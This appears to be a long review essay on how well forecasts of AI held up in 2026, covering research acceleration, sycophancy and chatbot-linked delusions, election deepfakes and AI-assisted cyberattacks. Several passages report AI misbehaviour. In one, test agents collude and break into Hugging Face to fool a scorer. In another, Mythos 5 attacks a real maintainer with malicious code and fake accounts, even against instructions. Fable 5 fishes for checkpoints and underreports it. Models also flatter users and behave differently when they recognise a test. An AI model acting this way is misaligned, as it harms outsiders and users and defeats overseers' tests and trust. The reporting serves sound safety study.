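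Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

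Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implied for their own forecasts. They estimated that AI's contribution alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. If their reading of METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' on Olympiad gold.

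In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. By November, everyone in the group expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. One of their methods, extrapolating Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helped them, gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a later date when it also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

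### What outsiders could not see

The acceleration surprised some people partly because not everyone had the same evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its author's surprise, which was mainly that other people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a speedup estimate of at least 1.5 with one of its models, yet the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. Someone with data on only the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and no change in the underlying pace.

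Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Even in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

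People had foreseen that AI might speed up AI research, but not by how much. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic's staff had good grounds to expect a speedup factor near two. Most outsiders did not, partly because of secrecy, as with the atomic bomb. The speed of AI progress made the secrecy a bigger problem, because public evidence went out of date within months.

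### A loop, or a single jump

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must then have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each new idea also takes more work than the last, so she estimates perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

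Her reasoning also suggests that simple extrapolation is unreliable, because ideas keep getting harder to find and AI must help more each year just to keep progress at twice its old pace. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, does the same kind of calculation forwards, from engineering speed to overall progress, and gets a much smaller speedup. It estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress depends on more than labour.

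In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the share rises by the same number of percentage points over the next six months, it will reach about 51 per cent by February 2027. Extending the trend in log-odds, the method that worked for FrontierMath, gives at least 92 per cent. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Even if Claude led most of the tasks, people could still be doing the few on which progress depended.

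The speed-up at Anthropic may have come from a change in training rather than from AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread still active in late 2026, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company began training "thinking" models. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores across the industry to April of that year. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's models sped up about a year later and then improved along a roughly straight line, so perhaps the company had just adopted the same kind of training later.

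METR's staff accepted that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thought it was continuing mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted their reasons. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic should keep improving at about its new pace, and forecasters can extrapolate from the steeper trend. But if AI's speedup of AI research is compounding, the pace should keep rising. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

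OpenAI's figures raise a similar problem. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

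gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a company catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone.

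The loss figures are also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR's researchers were trying by December to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two capability indexes had not. Their hypothesis was that models differ in how well they use extra output.

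### Inventing a method from scratch

In the simple model, AI does all the research, which it could not do in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method published by people, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method was too recent for either model to have seen.

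Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains once the researchers allowed for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, which reduces the time saved. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still did not match it.

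This result is compatible with METR's estimate. Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a research project alone, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, judge the results and give AI the parts it does well. METR's staff also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI can make researchers much faster even if it can't replace them, but as long as they have to choose the ideas and check the results, their speed limits how fast AI research can go.

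The test covered only one method, and a published method is usually one success among many failed attempts. A human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen well short. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. Still, the weakness extended beyond inventing methods. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

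### AI as a forecaster

Faster AI might also improve forecasting, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped. By July 2026, several AI systems probably forecast about as well as superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test takes some questions from public data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets. AI had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above their median on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events that call for judgement.

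The Institute described the results as parity because the margins of error overlapped too much to show that AI was better. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on the 2026 questions. Forecasters had expected AI to take longer. In a survey the Institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

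Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives several reasons to discount such a result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it wrote this before the July results, when people still had a clear lead on market questions. But some of its objections concern the test's design. The human and AI forecasts are for different questions, and many questions favour whoever can process the most data.

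The Institute also tests many systems, so one may beat the superforecasters by luck. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of beating them, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The systems answer many of the same questions, however, so their results are not independent. Luck is also a weaker explanation when several systems reach about the same level, as they had by July.

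AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but not surpassed them, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. ForecastBench also does not test people who work in teams, share evidence and revise their forecasts. If skilled people are already close to the limit of what the data allow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, that would explain the result. AI could still surpass the superforecasters later, as it has surpassed most earlier limits that people expected to hold.

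Even if AI forecasters were only as accurate as human ones, they could help by making it practical to update good forecasts every day. That would have been useful in a year when human forecasts of AI research went out of date in three months. But an AI forecaster with only public data would have lacked the same internal figures that Kokotajlo and his colleagues lacked. ForecastBench ranks a system about 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so a high rank shows skill at forecasting weeks ahead. Nobody yet knows how well the same systems would predict the effects of AI over ten years.

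## Chatbots used by a billion people

Kokotajlo's early predictions about training costs and chip controls came from *What 2026 looks like*, a story he published in August 2021 that covers each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and then did the same for each later year. Those years are now almost over, so people can check his predictions about society too.

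### A forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo was right about much of the technology. He expected companies to build chatbots from programs that predict text, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and by 2026 sell assistants that could do useful work. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely correct and seven completely wrong. The scorer spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, but had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. The main social predictions had mixed results.

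| What Kokotajlo predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2026, "hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots" | More than a billion did |
| "Many people start treating chatbots as friends" | They did |
| By 2024, chatbots' audience is "mostly captured already" and growth has slowed | The audience kept growing fast |
| A company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, and it starts "blatantly stalling" | In 2025 OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for pleasing users, and it flattered them |
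| In 2024, AI boosts "much of the politically-relevant content" on American social media | Nobody has shown an effect of that size |
| By 2026, "the Internet is now divided into territories", each with its own censorship and propaganda | This did not happen |

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to grade his own predictions. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he was still very unsure how much of it there was, since the people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. He had predicted the technology by asking what the obvious next step would be, but the politics by extending a trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he expected them to do this more effectively with AI until conservatives built their own internet. Then Elon Musk bought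 Twitter, and several companies became neutral or moved towards Donald Trump.

### The flattering update of April 2025

After a language model has learned to predict text, OpenAI has it write responses, rates them using several "reward signals", and makes the highly rated kinds more likely. These signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

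A small shift in the weights can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a candid response scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, then

candid score − flattering score = (8 − 3*w*) − (6 + 3*w*) = 2 − 6*w*

Training favours the candid response if *w* is below a third and the flattering one if it is above. An engineer who raised *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would make training favour the flattering response without meaning to.

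OpenAI's automated tests went well, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The company also tested several versions on a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people preferred the responses of the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to come back to it each day. Flattery looked like an improvement on those measures. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone said that this version felt off, but OpenAI relied on the user data.

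OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users noticed the change at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

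In Kokotajlo's earlier story, the company easily fixed a very similar mistake by adjusting the reward. OpenAI's correction was less complete. Users made it withdraw the obviously flattering version within five days, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so the version, with its subtler flattery, remained the default for about four months, until the company released GPT-5 in August.

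### Companions and delusions

Many people use chatbots for company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16 per cent of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 52 per cent of teenagers said they did so regularly. Replika, an app for creating a chatbot friend, reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

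In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The company was checking conversations for fraud and foreign propaganda at the time, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases of what people call "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiralling".

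*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models mathematically how a chatbot's flattery could cause a delusional spiral even in someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. A simpler calculation shows the idea. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he has made a great discovery, so the odds are 1 to 99. He believes that the chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of true ideas and 20 per cent of false ones. Each time it agrees, he should multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If he treats each answer as new evidence, four agreements bring the odds to 256 to 99, or a 72 per cent chance. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever he said, its answers gave him no evidence, and the chance is still 1 per cent.

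OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so even a tiny percentage of them was a lot of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
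| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been psychotic or suicidal anyway, and some are counted in more than one row. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, these errors would make up 0.05 per cent of users, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania.

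Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed affection. The researchers chose these people because something had gone wrong, so the study can be used to describe these spirals but not to estimate how common they are. It also has no comparison group, so chatbots may have flattered other users just as much.

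Hospital records cover many more people but in much less detail. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis appeared to have worsened because they used a chatbot. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and to have triggered new symptoms in only three who were previously healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among psychotic patients whom chatbots had not harmed, so chatbot use may be riskiest early in the illness.

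Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this fits with the model's known sycophancy but does not establish a cause. The evidence is weak because more than half of the study period fell after that date and the number of chatbot users was rising rapidly. Bergson and colleagues also say that their rate agrees with OpenAI's figures, but their rate is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed signs of one in a single week.

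A Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records found 38 patients who seemed to have been harmed by chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is 0.07 per cent, about five times the rate in Tennessee, partly because the Danish researchers also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks it found only "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors seldom record what their patients discuss with chatbots.

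There is therefore fairly good evidence that chatbots have reinforced some people's delusions, but poor evidence on how often they cause them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found just seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, however, a chatbot designed for therapy significantly reduced the symptoms of people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list.

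### Elections

While few people were studying delusions, many were preparing for AI to corrupt elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying content that "could destabilize societies". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted no such catastrophe. At the end of the year they checked their prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which reviewed every case that WIRED had collected from elections around the world.

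Half of the uses of AI were not deceptive. *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. AI had made fakes cheaper, but cost had not been limiting their number. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more useful to ask why people want false stories than how many can be produced.

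The best-known American fake of that year was a January phone message that imitated President Biden's voice. It cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make. PolitiFact observes that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges. Two of the main false stories in the weeks before the vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, to limit their legal and reputational risks.

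By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements in the midterm campaigns. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democrats in invented scenes. Extrapolating from 2024 would not have predicted this increase of more than 2,700-fold.

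The AI-generated political advertisements do not seem to have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents faked most often, won a Texas Senate seat for the Democrats. But no one can tell from an election result how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements, and Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still list AI's effectiveness as an open question.

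Foreign influence campaigns also continued. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had placed almost 100 of their stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. This shows that AI can get propaganda published, but not that the propaganda changed anyone's vote. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

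AI may come to influence elections more by answering ordinary questions than through fakes. Xinhua cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and two in five had already seen election information in an AI search summary. Allies of both parties now study how chatbots describe candidates and how to change those descriptions. Kokotajlo had expected technology companies to use chatbots to steer voters, but by 2026 campaigners were openly trying to influence chatbots' answers.

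### The people who saw it coming

By 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described how people became attached to ELIZA, his simple chatbot. It picked out a keyword such as "mother" and asked the user to say more about it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts his surprise that people found it comforting and empathetic, although it understood nothing they typed.

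OpenAI had more recent warnings. In 2020 Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many customers fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika started to charge for erotic messages, some customers wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models by 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

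Østergaard predicted the delusions in August 2023, when he warned in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might be risky for people prone to them. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he based this warning on a "gut feeling" after trying chatbots himself. He also reasoned that people who are developing a delusion need someone to bring them back to reality, and a chatbot trained on users' approval tends to agree with them.

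Simple arithmetic could have given a rough idea of the scale of the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Among 500 million users, 5 per cent would be 25 million people. If a chatbot seriously worsened the condition of one in a thousand of them, it would harm 25,000 people. Nobody in 2023 had evidence for the one-in-a-thousand rate, so the true number could have been ten times higher or lower. Even 2,500 people would have been enough to justify testing for the problem.

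Most people thus did not foresee the delusions, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but this kind of harm was foreseeable. The flattering update was even easier to foresee because a test for flattery already existed. The forecasts about elections made the opposite mistake of predicting too much harm. People correctly predicted that anyone would be able to make convincing fakes, but they also assumed that voters would believe them. Many of them were looking for harm from propagandists, while OpenAI's problem began when it tried to make its product more pleasant to use.

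### One change for everyone

With so many users, a company can cause serious harm that its own trials are too small to detect. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to know whether an update raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, it would have needed this many people in each of two groups:

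*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent requires a sample size, *n*, of about 1.2 million. Among 800 million users, that rise would affect 80,000 more people each week. Flattery itself is much easier to detect because it appears in ordinary conversations, and a few hundred of them might have been enough to reveal it.

A rare harm may not appear in a trial, so it is more practical to test for the behaviour that might cause it. But this works only if someone has already identified the behaviour. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The researchers had suspected that a realistic voice would make people more attached to the chatbot, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social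 outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and unhappy people may have used it more.

A fix to the model also reaches every user. OpenAI estimates that the changes it made to GPT-5 by October 2025 cut the rate of inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult examples found a smaller improvement, of 39 to 52 per cent, but disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses.

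Correcting the model does not undo what has already happened to its users. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and took his own life in April. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

Some users also disliked the safer model, GPT-5, because they found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever before. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

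## Cyberattacks in 2026

A cyberattack can harm people who have never used AI, unlike OpenAI's flattering chatbot, which harmed some of the people who chose to talk to it. In 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers used AI agents in their attacks much more than before. That summer, agents that OpenAI and the British government were testing attacked outsiders without being told to. Comparing forecasts of these two kinds of attack helps show whether an AI agent's behavior is harder to predict than a person's.

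### A rise that officials expected

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined cheap AI models with software meant for testing an organisation's own defences. These tools work faster than a human hacker, search more thoroughly, adjust at once when an attempt fails and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least until someone builds stealthier tools.

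The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) describes cyberattack campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI sees a wider shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" but does not say how many such attacks there have been. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

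Officials had expected something like this for years.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | AI will increase the number and impact of attacks within two years, mostly through existing methods | Right about the methods, but the "marked rise" began about eight months after the two years ended |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027 | Apparently right, since people still direct the attacks |
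| June 2026 | Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries | AI will transform attack and defence within months | The rise began about three months later |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies | Organisations have only months to prepare | The rise began within weeks |
| November 2026 | NCSC | Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | The FBI dated campaigns in such sectors worldwide to October |

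beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises the companies' letter, and the last forecast comes from the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC and the FBI may not mean the same thing by an attack on critical infrastructure, because the FBI includes the theft of data from government offices.

The record looks good partly because most of these warnings were easy to get right. Predicting that cyberattacks will increase has been safe for decades, and the warnings gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Some of the companies also sell security products. The forecasts from June and August were more informative because they predicted that the change would come within months.

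Officials could make such forecasts because they understood what attackers want. In the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If an attack has a probability *p* of success, would earn *V* and costs *c*, it is profitable on average when

*pV* > *c*

If a criminal has a 2 per cent chance of extorting $5,000 from a small business, the attempt is worth $100 on average. That would justify spending $10 on computing but not $500 on a skilled hacker's time. Cheaper attacks therefore put many more businesses at risk, even if criminals invent no new methods.

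The rise in attacks was easier to predict than to measure. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing far more security flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Horne's warning and this later statement may concern different kinds of attack. If they do not, the NCSC was forecasting a change that had begun about two months earlier.

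The tools were also hard to withdraw. An open-source program called Artex appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup reports that by 24 November a search had found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, about 90 per cent of which had first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and security staff, but the program kept spreading after the original was gone.

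### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

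OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of security exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

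Within hours, the group of agents had found a way to produce the hidden text without doing the exercises. However, they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and most do not seem to have been looking for answers. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 using the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

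These findings have some limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The number of agents made the incident both more likely and harder to predict from a small trial. If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *q* of finding a way to communicate, then

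probability that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000. A trial with 100 agents would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but with 20,000 agents the chance is about 86 per cent. A single discovery can spread, because the agent that makes it may leave messages for others to find. Copies of a model can fail together because they share a flaw. Shared information was another reason these agents failed together.

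### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. It was running a security exercise on a simulated network and had given the agents real internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

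In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI staff stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to test whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. The more they added, the more likely Mythos 5 was to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked every time it resumed the task, even with all 16 additions.

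When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. They also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and never gave equally bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task.

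Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 invented scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
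| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models had low rates, but they more often recognised that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave worse in a situation that did not look like a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated. It might have been more cautious with real targets.

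Incidents as serious as these seem to have been rare. Anthropic found four others involving its own models, all in security tests. It then searched its records for more, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out, and found no others of similar severity.

### What people had predicted about the agents

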